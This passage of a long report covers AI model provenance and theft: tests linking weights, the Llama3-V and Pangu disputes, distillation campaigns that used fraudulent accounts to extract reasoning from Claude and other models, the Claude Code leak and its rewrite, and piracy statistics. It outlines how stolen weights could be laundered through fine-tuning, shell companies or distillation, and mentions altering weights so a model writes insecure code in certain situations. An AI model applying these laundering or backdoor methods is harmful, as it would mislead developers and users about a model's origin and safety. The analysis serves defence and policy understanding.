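The group attacked its own method by retraining parts of a fine-tune of Llama 2 from scratch. They replaced the block containing the hidden units in one layer with a new block twice as wide, trained it to imitate the old one, and repeated this for each of the 32 layers. The test still found the relationship every time. But they replaced only one block at a time, and a thief with a large budget could replace many. They also concede that the second test lacks the first one's mathematical guarantee, although its results on 141 independent pairs were as expected.

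Merges that copy whole layers are fairly easy to detect. The second test can compare every layer of one model with every layer of another, and it showed which layers Meta kept when it cut an 8-billion-weight Llama model down to 3 billion. It should work equally well on wolfram's stacked versions of Miqu. Averaged merges, like those that spread NovelAI's weights, are harder to detect, and the paper does not test them. The similarity should fall as the stolen share falls, and if all the merged models share a lawful ancestor, the test will find a relationship even when none of them was stolen.

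These tests also require both sets of weights. Hugging Face could not screen uploads for a closed model unless the developer shared the weights it was trying to protect, so the developer would have to do the checking itself. If a company keeps its copy on its own servers and sells only the model's answers, the developer would need a court order or a cooperative insider to see the weights.

### Evidence from outputs alone

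*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to test whether a service runs a copied model without access to its weights. Language models tend to memorise text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier, so the order of the training data leaves a faint trace that fine-tuned copies inherit. To look for this trace, the developer checks whether the suspect model predicts later passages from the training data better than earlier ones. An independently trained model's predictions should not correlate with that order, so the developer can calculate an exact p-value.

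In the paper's tests, the trace survived in most fine-tunes of small open models. Testing is also possible when the developer has only text that the suspect model wrote. But all the tests are fairly expensive, because they need either a great many tokens from the suspect model or several retrained models for comparison. The suspect model's provider could also make testing harder by limiting queries or withholding the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

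To persuade anyone else, a developer also has to reveal something about its training data. The paper notes that companies may be unwilling to do this because of copyright liability or competition, and suggests disclosing only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A company that trained on pirated books would have good reason to be careful about what it showed a court.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

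Two disputes over openly released models show how such evidence works. Neither involved theft, so the accused risked damage to their reputations far more than a lawsuit.

In late May 2024 three students, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about images. They claimed it rivalled much larger commercial systems and had cost less than $500 to train. Within days, users noticed that its code and settings closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese start-up ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. Someone seemed to have renamed variables and reformatted the code.

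Both teams said they had started from Meta's Llama 3, so similar weights in the language part would have proved little, just as with Miqu and Llama 2. The most convincing evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua, and made many of the same mistakes as MiniCPM. MiniCPM's developers had trained it to do this using images that they had scanned and labelled themselves and had not published, so the training data worked as an accidental watermark. The developers also reported that Llama3-V behaved much like MiniCPM with a little random noise added to its weights. Such noise changes every number in the file but does little to hide their origin.

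The two Stanford students apologised in early June and withdrew the model, saying their third team member had written the code. MiniCPM was free for research, and they could have built on it openly with credit. They lost the project within about a week, without a court case or takedown notice, because others in their field no longer believed them.

### Pangu and Qwen

The second dispute ended less clearly. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE. A few days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller open model from its rival Alibaba.

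HonestAGI had measured how widely the weights varied in certain parts of each layer, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Someone who claimed to have worked on Pangu then anonymously posted an account of copying inside the team, which outsiders could not verify.

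A correlation of 0.927 means little without a p-value or some other measure of how often unrelated models score as high. Critics of HonestAGI objected that two independent models can have a high correlation because the variation in a model's weights often changes in a similar way from the first layer to the last. Zhu and colleagues' first test avoids this problem because its pairing of units should be random for any two independent models, even if their designs share patterns.

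Huawei did not withdraw Pangu, and Alibaba seems not to have publicly joined the accusation. Qwen's licence already allowed commercial use, so even if HonestAGI was right, Huawei's main legal fault would have been leaving out the required notices. The accusation was embarrassing mainly because Huawei had promoted Pangu as developed on its own chips. A large company with a plausible denial could withstand that embarrassment much more easily than the students could, especially when the evidence was disputed.

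## Models accused of being trained on a rival's outputs, 2025–2026

HonestAGI accused Huawei of copying another company's weights. Since January 2025, American developers have accused several Chinese companies of training their models on answers from ChatGPT, Claude and other closed systems, which a company can do without having those systems' weights. These accusations are still relevant to stolen weights because the accused companies publish their models under open licences, and users have had to decide whether the accusations matter to them.

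### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing one. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" 70%, "so" 20% and "but" 10%, and chooses "therefore". A developer distilling its own model can train the student to match all three probabilities, while an outsider who pays for access usually sees only the chosen word.

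If the student gives "therefore" a probability of 0.40, its error on that word, by the usual measure, is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this error. If the probability rose to 0.70, the error would fall to −ln 0.70 = 0.36. Over many thousands of answers, the student learns to respond more like the teacher without copying the teacher's weights.

In November 2024, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers described a small example of training on a rival's outputs. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. This kind of copying requires a capable model to start from and computers to train it, and the trained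 model does not acquire all the abilities of the model it copies.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. These terms bind the account holder, not a hospital that later downloads the distilled model. OpenAI's terms also give users whatever rights the company has in the outputs, so it could hardly claim copyright in them.

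A trade-secret claim is possible, since American law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and many of the alleged campaigns used false accounts. In a 2020 dispute over life-insurance quotes, a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy much of a database could be improper even though anyone could look up each quote. A developer would still have to identify the secret revealed by the answers it sold. The best candidate is probably the model's reasoning, which developers try to hide from customers.

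### What the American companies allege

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek had just released R1, a free model that rivalled OpenAI's best. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House's China committee about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed to have detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences.

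Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says connects the company to them |
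|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Even that share could be useful training data, since DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in a late stage of training R1. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers against set criteria. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

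Anthropic published its counts and a summary of its methods but not the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attributions or tell how much of the material went into a published model. A company can also send millions of requests for ordinary reasons, such as testing or programming, although it would not normally need thousands of false accounts for that. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well, and in September it said it had disrupted attacks by seven Chinese laboratories since its first post, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

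### The government's findings

The House's China committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. A year later the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

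SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes an advisory in which U.S. agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how the accused Chinese companies develop models. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but SecureWorld notes that they offer this as an inference and present no direct evidence of state direction.

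According to SecureWorld, the agencies say in the advisory that a campaign that began in late 2024 fed the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and that its targets included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before any of those three targets came out, so answers from those three could only have improved later DeepSeek models. The agencies also say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Fable 5 could have contributed to the last stages of training but hardly to the long run that gave K3 its basic abilities.

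Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring of 2026 that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. The September advisory added details of models and methods, but no test that an outsider could repeat.

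### What the accused say

DeepSeek gave its fullest response to the accusation when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which may include text generated by OpenAI's models. One reviewer, an engineer at Hugging Face, thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that the method could work without OpenAI's data. This evidence makes DeepSeek's account plausible but does not establish how DeepSeek trained R1.

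Moonshot denied that K3's improvement came from distillation and attributed it to changes in the model's architecture (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). None of the six companies immediately replied to Bloomberg's questions about the September advisory (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry called the advisory baseless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. According to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry also said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. This is a fair point about the technique but a weak reply to the charge of fraud, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows training other models on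 its outputs.

In private, some Chinese developers seem less sure of their position. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

### Who used the models anyway

Microsoft had more reason than most companies to take the accusation against DeepSeek seriously. It was OpenAI's largest investor, and Bloomberg reported at the end of January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in late 2024. Microsoft still added R1 to its Azure catalogue that same week, and Amazon began offering the model a day later.

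Other American companies and universities were just as quick to build on DeepSeek's R1, and they named it openly. In February the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions China censors. A Berkeley group built a mathematics model, DeepScaleR, on one of R1's smaller versions. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had trained a model called s1 on answers from Google's Gemini, and soon made an improved version using R1's answers instead.

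By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Nature*. In a study published that December with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the model marketplace OpenRouter reported that DeepSeek's models had handled 14.4 trillion tokens of its traffic in about a year, more than any other developer's open-weight models and over three times as many as Meta's. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens. Its customers are mostly programmers and hobbyists looking for low prices, so these models' share among large businesses was probably smaller.

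Most of that traffic came before Anthropic accused Moonshot and MiniMax. In March 2026, less than a month after the accusation, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor that was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The announcement did not mention a base model. Within about a day, a user found the name Kimi in the model's technical identifier, and Anysphere acknowledged the source. Anysphere may have stayed quiet because of the accusation, because the base was Chinese, or because it wanted credit for its own work. Moonshot publicly confirmed that the use was authorised.

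Critics accused Moonshot of distillation again as soon as it released Kimi K3 in July, but Dell and NVIDIA still carried the model. *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story republished by Broadband Breakfast, reported in September that K3 was making inroads in the United States. Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen is weaker evidence that such accusations don't deter companies, because its chief executive praised Qwen in October 2025, months before Anthropic accused Alibaba.

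Stigma alone therefore did little to stop adoption, even by companies that had lawyers and did business with the accusers. Many users may have disbelieved the accusations, or thought them hypocritical because the accusers had trained on other people's writing without asking. Others could believe the accusations and still use the models safely, because they had a licence from the company that had trained the weights. Large cloud companies had such a licence for R1 but not for Miqu, which suggests that the missing licence deterred them from Miqu more than any disapproval of copying did.

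### Bans for other reasons

Many governments restricted DeepSeek, but they rarely mentioned copying. Italy's data-protection authority blocked its chatbot in January 2025 because the company had not adequately explained how it handled personal data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices the following week, citing security risks. South Korea's privacy regulator halted new downloads of the app in February, and they resumed in April.

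These measures mostly concern a service that sends users' text to China. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. Microsoft drew the same distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that employees could not use DeepSeek's app because of where the data went and the risk of Chinese propaganda in its answers, but Microsoft was then selling access to R1 on its own servers.

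Two proposals from 2026 go further and cover the weights themselves. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit the models of at least ten Chinese companies, as well as "derivative models" that others make from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Both were still proposals in mid-October.

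Zhou's list of ten companies from the Senate bill includes Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi, which the September advisory did not accuse, and omits StepFun, which it did accuse. The bill evidently selects models by national origin rather than by evidence of distillation. Its definition of a derivative could still be useful against stolen weights, since an agency could apply it without deciding who owned the original. But a contractor would have to know what its software was built on, and the makers of some NovelAI merges could not have said what their models were built on.

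### Sanctions and the users of a sanctioned model

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, is the main American bill aimed at distillation itself. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition applies only if the attacker evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, or from their timing relative to the other model's development. This definition covers whoever queries the closed model, and a separate definition covers foreign suppliers of the accounts. Neither covers a company that later downloads the resulting model.

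A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill would require the government to publish a list of attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List. It would also allow the president to block their property, which could affect users much more seriously.

The Entity List restricts exports to a company but not downloads from it. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, saying it had helped China's military modernise. Cerebras, an American chip company, has since sold access to Zhipu's GLM models. Listing a developer for distillation would make companies screen their dealings with it more carefully, but would not by itself make it illegal to run the published weights.

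Blocking sanctions generally prohibit Americans from dealing in any property in which the sanctioned company has an interest. An American firm that paid Moonshot for a licence or technical support would have to stop. The law is less clear for a firm that downloaded free weights before the sanctions. Just Security warns that such sanctions would raise "hard questions" for American companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models, and recommends giving them time to adjust. A firm that had already downloaded the weights might rely on an exception in the sanctions statute for "informational materials", which federal judges cited in 2020 when they blocked orders against TikTok. No court seems to have decided whether that exception covers weights.

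Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that sanctions would be "on the table" if distillation crossed into intellectual-property theft. By 15 October the government had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. It appears not to have done so by early December either, or to have imposed blocking sanctions, and no American developer appears to have sued any of the six companies over distillation. The government may not need a new law, because the act it used against Zhisuan and MiraclePlus already covers significant theft of trade secrets, but it would have to show that distillation qualifies.

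For now, the developers rely mainly on technical defences. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new restrictions had cut the amount of reasoning text people could extract by 90 to 99%. The American rule that VOA discusses restricts Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad, which could delay their next models but does not affect users of existing ones.

### Stolen weights under an open licence

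A thief could try to get the same reception for a stolen model by having a front company fine-tune the weights, rename the model, invent an account of its training and publish it under a permissive licence. The licence would be worthless, but an innocent customer would have little legal exposure until someone told it about the theft.

If a shell company released a stolen frontier model, a customer's lawyers would find a licence, a company and a technical report. The company's history might make them suspicious, because it would include no earlier versions of the model, few known staff and no sign of the thousands of chips needed to train it. DeepSeek, by contrast, had published a series of weaker models and detailed papers by named researchers before R1. Journalists and rival engineers would probably ask about the shell company's history within days, although their suspicions would not identify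 whose model had been stolen.

The victim could be sure much sooner by downloading the published weights and comparing them with its own, using tests like those that linked Miqu to Llama 2. For a fine-tuned copy, this should take hours or days, most of it spent moving very large files. Outsiders could only look for weaker clues, such as whether the new model divides text into tokens exactly as a commercial service does. Users took only days to connect Llama3-V with MiniCPM, and that case involved a much less important model.

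To convince others, the victim could let a neutral expert examine both sets of weights in confidence. A large host would probably remove the file before the result came in, and big customers would probably stop using the model once their lawyers had read the accusation. A final judgment could take years. In Europe, a court may let a user who acquired a trade secret innocently pay compensation instead of having to stop using it, which could help a business that had already built a product on the model. Smaller hosts and private users could keep their copies, as they did with NovelAI's model.

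Distillation would hide the theft much better. A laboratory that secretly held stolen weights could run the model on its own servers and use it to train a separate student model. The laboratory would see the stolen model's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, with no account to lose and no limit on questions. Comparing the student's weights with the stolen ones would reveal nothing, and the owner would have no account records like those Anthropic used to accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot. Similar answers would be poor evidence, since a model can learn from text on the web to use another model's phrases or even claim to be Claude.

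Only a competent laboratory could train its own model on a stolen model's outputs, because it would need a strong model to start from and enough chips to run the stolen one at scale. The new model would probably also be somewhat weaker than the stolen one. But the laboratory could release it under its own name and license the weights, since it really would have trained them. Unless an insider revealed the theft, a Western company would have less reason to avoid the new model than Microsoft had to avoid R1.

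## The Claude Code source leak of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak involved no theft and no model weights. But a programmer used AI tools to rewrite part of the code overnight and released the result openly, which raises the question of whether someone could turn a stolen model into a lawful one in the same way.

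Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that the leaked code was a "harness". A harness connects a model to the user's files and tools and determines what information the model receives at each step. The Claude models stayed on Anthropic's servers. Customers could already install and run Claude Code, so the leak mainly let people, including competitors, see how it worked.

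### One notice and 8,100 repositories

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages. Before release, a tool compresses the source code into a form that people can barely follow. The tool can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026), Anthropic forgot to exclude this file from version 2.1.88. The file was 59.8 MB and exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* reports that Anthropic blamed human error and said there had been no security breach.

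Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. GitHub users can copy a repository with one click, which creates a linked "fork". Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků*, a Czech article on the leak, reported more than 41,500 forks of one repository.

Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub a copyright notice against the repository nirholas/claude-code. As Meta had done over LLaMA, it claimed that most of the forks infringed too. GitHub accepts such a claim for networks of more than 100 repositories, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled over 8,100 repositories. Most were disabled because they were linked to the one Anthropic had named, although some accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, describe 8,100 separate requests.

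Many of the disabled repositories contained nothing from the leak. They were forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code's users. One developer, known as Theo, lost a fork in which he had only edited a set of instructions. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic then cut its request to one repository and 96 forks. That was about 1% of what GitHub had disabled.

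GitHub had tried to prevent such mistakes years earlier. Its 2014 announcement, *A Better DMCA Process*, said that forks often differ from the original and that copyright owners would have to investigate and report each one. GitHub later made an exception for large networks of forks, which spares owners this work when a leak spreads quickly but can also make lawful users lose their repositories. Anthropic had used the exception before, in a March 2025 notice over earlier copies of Claude Code that led GitHub to take down 438 repositories.

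The leaked code also moved to hosts that were less likely to cooperate. According to the website corsummit, which relayed a report by the news outlet Decrypt, copies appeared on decentralised code-sharing services within minutes of the takedowns. One came with the message "Will never be taken down." The 59.8 MB source map takes about five seconds to download at 100 Mbit/s, so Anthropic could not realistically have acted before people had copies. A stolen model as large as Kimi K3 would take more than a day, giving its owner more time to respond.

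### A rewrite before sunrise

Sigrid Jin, a Korean programmer and heavy user of Claude Code, woke at 4 a.m. to news of the leak. Writing as instructkr (2026) in *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, he recalled that his girlfriend feared Anthropic might sue him just for having the code on his computer. He used OpenAI's Codex, a competing programming assistant, to rewrite the main features in another language, Python, and published the result before sunrise. Slashdot (2026) carried a press report that the rewrite was meant to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

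Fear of legal action therefore affected Jin, but he changed the code rather than dropping the project. He reported that the new version, which he called claw-code, collected 50,000 stars on GitHub in two hours. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, puts the total at 100,000 after one day and says no repository on GitHub had ever grown faster.

Jin had built less than readers might infer from the number of stars. The early Python program mainly printed lists and summaries of its own parts, and Jin acknowledged that it could not yet replace the original. Some people may also have starred the repository because it contained the leaked code at first. A full replacement took much longer than a night to build. By July 2026, ultraworkers' *claw code* offered a version in a third language, Rust, and kept the Python code only for reference.

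xAI, a large AI company, openly supported the project. According to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), Jin said that xAI had given him credit to use its Grok models, and that this "greatly helped with the rewrite". xAI took little risk because it supplied computing and did not put the code in its own products. People who only wanted an open programming assistant also had alternatives with a clearer history, including OpenAI's Codex program and Google's Gemini CLI.

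### What a clean room requires

Jin called claw-code a "clean-room" rewrite. Copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does, so others may write their own code that does the same thing. In a clean-room rewrite, one group studies the original and describes its functions, and a second group that has never seen the original writes new code from that description. Any similarities should then come from the task and not from copying.

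The software company Altai used a version of this method in 1989. A programmer who came from its competitor Computer Associates had brought source code with him and used it for about 30% of an Altai program. When Computer Associates sued, Altai locked the old code away and had other programmers rewrite the program. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld damages of $364,444 for the first version but found that the second did not infringe.

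| | Altai's second version | The first claw-code |
|---|---|---|
| Who had read the original | A programmer whom Altai kept away from the rewrite | Jin, who directed the rewrite |
| Who wrote the new code | Eight programmers who had not worked on the first version | OpenAI's Codex, under Jin's direction |
| Source of the design | A description of the functions needed | Jin's study of the exposed code |
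| Time taken | About six months | One night, for an incomplete version |

By this standard, claw-code was not a clean-room rewrite. Jin wrote that he had "originally studied the exposed codebase" and that the session included both reading its structure and producing the Python version. He also included a tool that compared the new code with a local copy of the leaked archive to see how much he still had to reproduce. Jenkins quotes a remark that the separation in such projects is "architectural, not cognitive".

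Jin could have come closer by having one AI session describe the functions of the leaked code, then giving only that description to a second session. But he would have had to show that the description contained none of the code. This approach will also become harder over time, because a model trained after March 2026 may have learned from copies of the leak online.

Claw-code could still be lawful without a clean room, since a clean room only provides evidence that nobody copied. Its legality would depend on whether Jin's code reproduces Anthropic's protected expression. The court in the Altai case set out a three-step test for this. A judge first describes the original program at several levels, from individual lines up to its overall structure. The judge then removes everything that copyright does not protect, such as steps dictated by efficiency or the need to work with other software.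 Finally, the judge compares what remains with the accused program.

A court would probably exclude a command for reading a file at the second step, because any programming assistant needs one. Anthropic's way of dividing its code into parts might survive that step, and Jin wrote that his version followed the original's file layout, the names of its main parts and its lists of commands and tools. Freire argues that translating code into another programming language can infringe if the translation keeps protected expression, including the code's structure. Ball thinks that studying code and then writing something similar is generally lawful. A court could plausibly agree with either of them on these facts.

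Rewriting the code also doesn't remove a trade-secret claim. The appeals court let Computer Associates pursue one against Altai even though Altai's rewritten program didn't infringe copyright, and the claim later failed only because the company had sued too late. American trade-secret law covers people who use a secret that they know they learned by accident or mistake, so Jin could not use Anthropic's own publication of the code as a defense. Anthropic would still have trouble proving that it took reasonable measures to protect the code, because it had already exposed Claude Code in a similar way in 2025. A developer whose guarded weights had been stolen would have a better case.

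### Code written by Claude

Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, which weakens Anthropic's copyright. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place the rule that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Courts have not decided how much a person must contribute. Ball points to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which concerns a picture made with hundreds of prompts and was still undecided in April 2026.

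Freire thinks Anthropic probably has some copyright protection because its engineers chose, arranged and revised what Claude produced. That would be enough for a takedown notice against exact copies of the whole codebase. It would help less against claw-code, because Anthropic would have to show that Jin had taken the parts its engineers contributed. Before suing in the United States, Anthropic would have to apply to register the code, and the Copyright Office tells applicants to identify and exclude substantial AI-written material. If Codex wrote most of claw-code, Jin may own little of his version either.

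Anthropic has apparently never tested this in court. By December 2026 there was no public sign of a lawsuit or settlement over claw-code. A lawsuit would have invited a ruling on who, if anyone, owns AI-written code, and Anthropic has much more AI-written code than the leaked files contain. Jin's project did become more careful about names. A later copy of its description, *claw code*, replaces "Anthropic" with "the original authors" and "Claude Code" with "Claw Code", so its account now begins with a leak of claw-code's own source.

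### Wine, ReactOS and tainted contributors

Older open-source projects have treated leaked code very differently. Wine lets people run Windows programs on Linux and other systems, using versions of Windows functions that its volunteers wrote themselves. It refuses contributions from anyone who has seen Microsoft's Windows source code, whether the code was stolen or shown to them under a confidentiality agreement. The only exceptions are a few components whose source Microsoft gives to programmers. After part of the Windows source leaked in 2004, programmers who looked at it could no longer contribute to Wine.

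The rule is strict because one tainted contribution can expose the whole project. Copyright owners rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the original and wrote something very similar. If a contributor has read the original, the owner only has to show the similarity. Any infringing lines go out with every copy of the program, and companies that distribute it can be liable even if they knew nothing about them. To fix the problem, the project has to find and replace everything that contributor wrote, along with any code that depends on it.

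A mere suspicion of copying disrupted ReactOS, a free operating system designed to run Windows software. In January 2006 Hartmut Birr, one of its developers, said that a short routine matched code in Windows XP and must have been copied. The routine's author, Alex Ionescu, replied that he had studied the Windows version but written his own, and that there was only one way to write it. He may have been right, but he could not easily prove it because he had seen the original.

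ReactOS closed access to its code later that month and started an audit, which was still under way in 2007. Its developers had to sign an agreement about how they would study Windows, and Wine refused work from several people connected with ReactOS. The volunteers accepted all this to avoid the risk of a lawsuit, though Microsoft does not seem to have sued either project.

Wine had more to lose than Jin did. Companies such as CodeWeavers build products on Wine and pay some of its developers, and Linux distributors include it in their systems. They would have to drop Wine if the ownership of its code became doubtful. Jin started with no such partners, and he gained a huge audience because his project was linked to a leak. A lawful project that hopes companies will use its code has good reason to turn away leaked material, even when hobbyists are sharing it openly.

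### Malware posing as the leak

People who went looking for the leaked code risked installing malware, a more immediate danger than a lawsuit. Trend Micro reports that within 24 hours, criminals had set up GitHub pages offering "leaked Claude Code" with extra features unlocked. Some appeared near the top of Google's results. The download contained a program that installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

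Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords that were created within a week of the leak, and confirmed malware in two of them. Although that share is small, a search engine can send many people to one malicious page. The group behind the malware had been disguising it as other software since February, including lawful products such as GitHub Copilot, so avoiding leaks would not have kept users entirely safe.

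Still, leaked files are harder to check. Leaked code has no official page like GitHub's page for Copilot, and takedown notices push people towards unfamiliar sites. A company's security team may therefore ban such downloads even if its lawyers see no problem. Criminals who already handle malware will be much less worried.

The danger of running stolen weights depends partly on the file format. Files in older formats, including the one used for NovelAI's leaked model, can run hidden commands when a program opens them. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and labels, so it avoids this problem, though a criminal can still put malware in an installer that comes with the weights. Someone could also alter the weights so that the model writes insecure code in certain situations, which a virus scanner would not detect.

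### Why weights have no equivalent rewrite

Jin could start a rewrite overnight because source code is readable. A programmer, or an AI tool, can see that a function searches a folder for a word and write another function that does the same. Nobody can read a trillion weights this way, so a second team would have no description from which to write different weights that give the model the same abilities.

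Fine-tuning or merging changes the weights, but the result is still derived from the stolen file. Getting weights with an independent origin requires training a model from scratch. Companies could afford to do this for the smaller LLaMA models, but GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. AI tools can write the training software faster, but training still requires running the calculations on chips.

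Distilling the stolen model would usually be cheaper than training one from scratch, but it wouldn't make the new model lawful, because collecting the stolen model's answers is itself a use of the trade secret. A small company that wanted a clear legal right to its model would do better to use an existing open-weight model.

The code and notes stolen along with the weights might spread more easily than the weights themselves. If a thief published a developer's training software and its methods for preparing data, other laboratories could rewrite the software and apply the methods to their own models. They would still risk a trade-secret claim, but the developer would need more than a comparison of weights to show that they had used the stolen material.

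## Pirated software in companies and in criminal hands

Jin rewrote the leaked Claude Code because he wanted to publish the result under his own name. Most people who pirate software just want to use it, so they install the finished product without paying and don't tell outsiders. The software industry has tried for decades to measure how often this happens. Ordinary companies and criminal gangs both pirate software, but they respond to very different kinds of legal pressure.

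### How much software is unlicensed

The best-known estimates come from BSA, a trade association for large software companies. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) estimated that 37% of the software people installed on personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed, down from 42% in 2011. At average prices, the unlicensed software was worth $46.3 billion. This appears to be BSA's last worldwide survey, and Revenera, a company that helps software makers find unlicensed users, was still quoting its figures in August 2026.

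| Country | Unlicensed share, 2011 | Unlicensed share, 2017 | Value of unlicensed software, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19% | 15% | $8.6 billion |
| Germany | 26% | 20% | $1.6 billion |
| Italy | 48% | 43% | $1.3 billion |
| Brazil | 53% | 46% | $1.7 billion |
| India | 63% | 56% | $2.5 billion |
| China | 77% | 66% | $6.8 billion |
| Indonesia | 86% | 83% | $1.1 billion |

The United States has the world's lowest rate of unlicensed software but the largest total, because Americans install so much software. BSA's rates cover both homes and offices, and it does not publish a separate rate for companies. Unlicensed software includes more than bootleg discs and downloads. An old article in The Independent mentions IT managers on tight budgets who installed a single copy on every PC in the office.

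Richer countries generally have lower piracy rates, but the law explains little of the difference. Greece and Germany both follow the EU's copyright rules, yet BSA put Greece at 61% and Germany at 20%. Income and the likelihood of enforcement probably both matter, but BSA's figures don't show how much each contributes.

### Estimating piracy by subtraction

IDC, a market-research company that worked for BSA, estimated the number of unlicensed copies indirectly. It estimated how many programs people had installed in each country, subtracted the number they had acquired legally, and treated the rest as unlicensed.

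Suppose one million computers in a country receive new software in a year, and a survey suggests an average of ten programs each, or 10 million installations in total. If software companies sold $240 million of programs there at an average price of $40, people acquired 6 million legally. The other 4 million are unlicensed, a rate of 40%.

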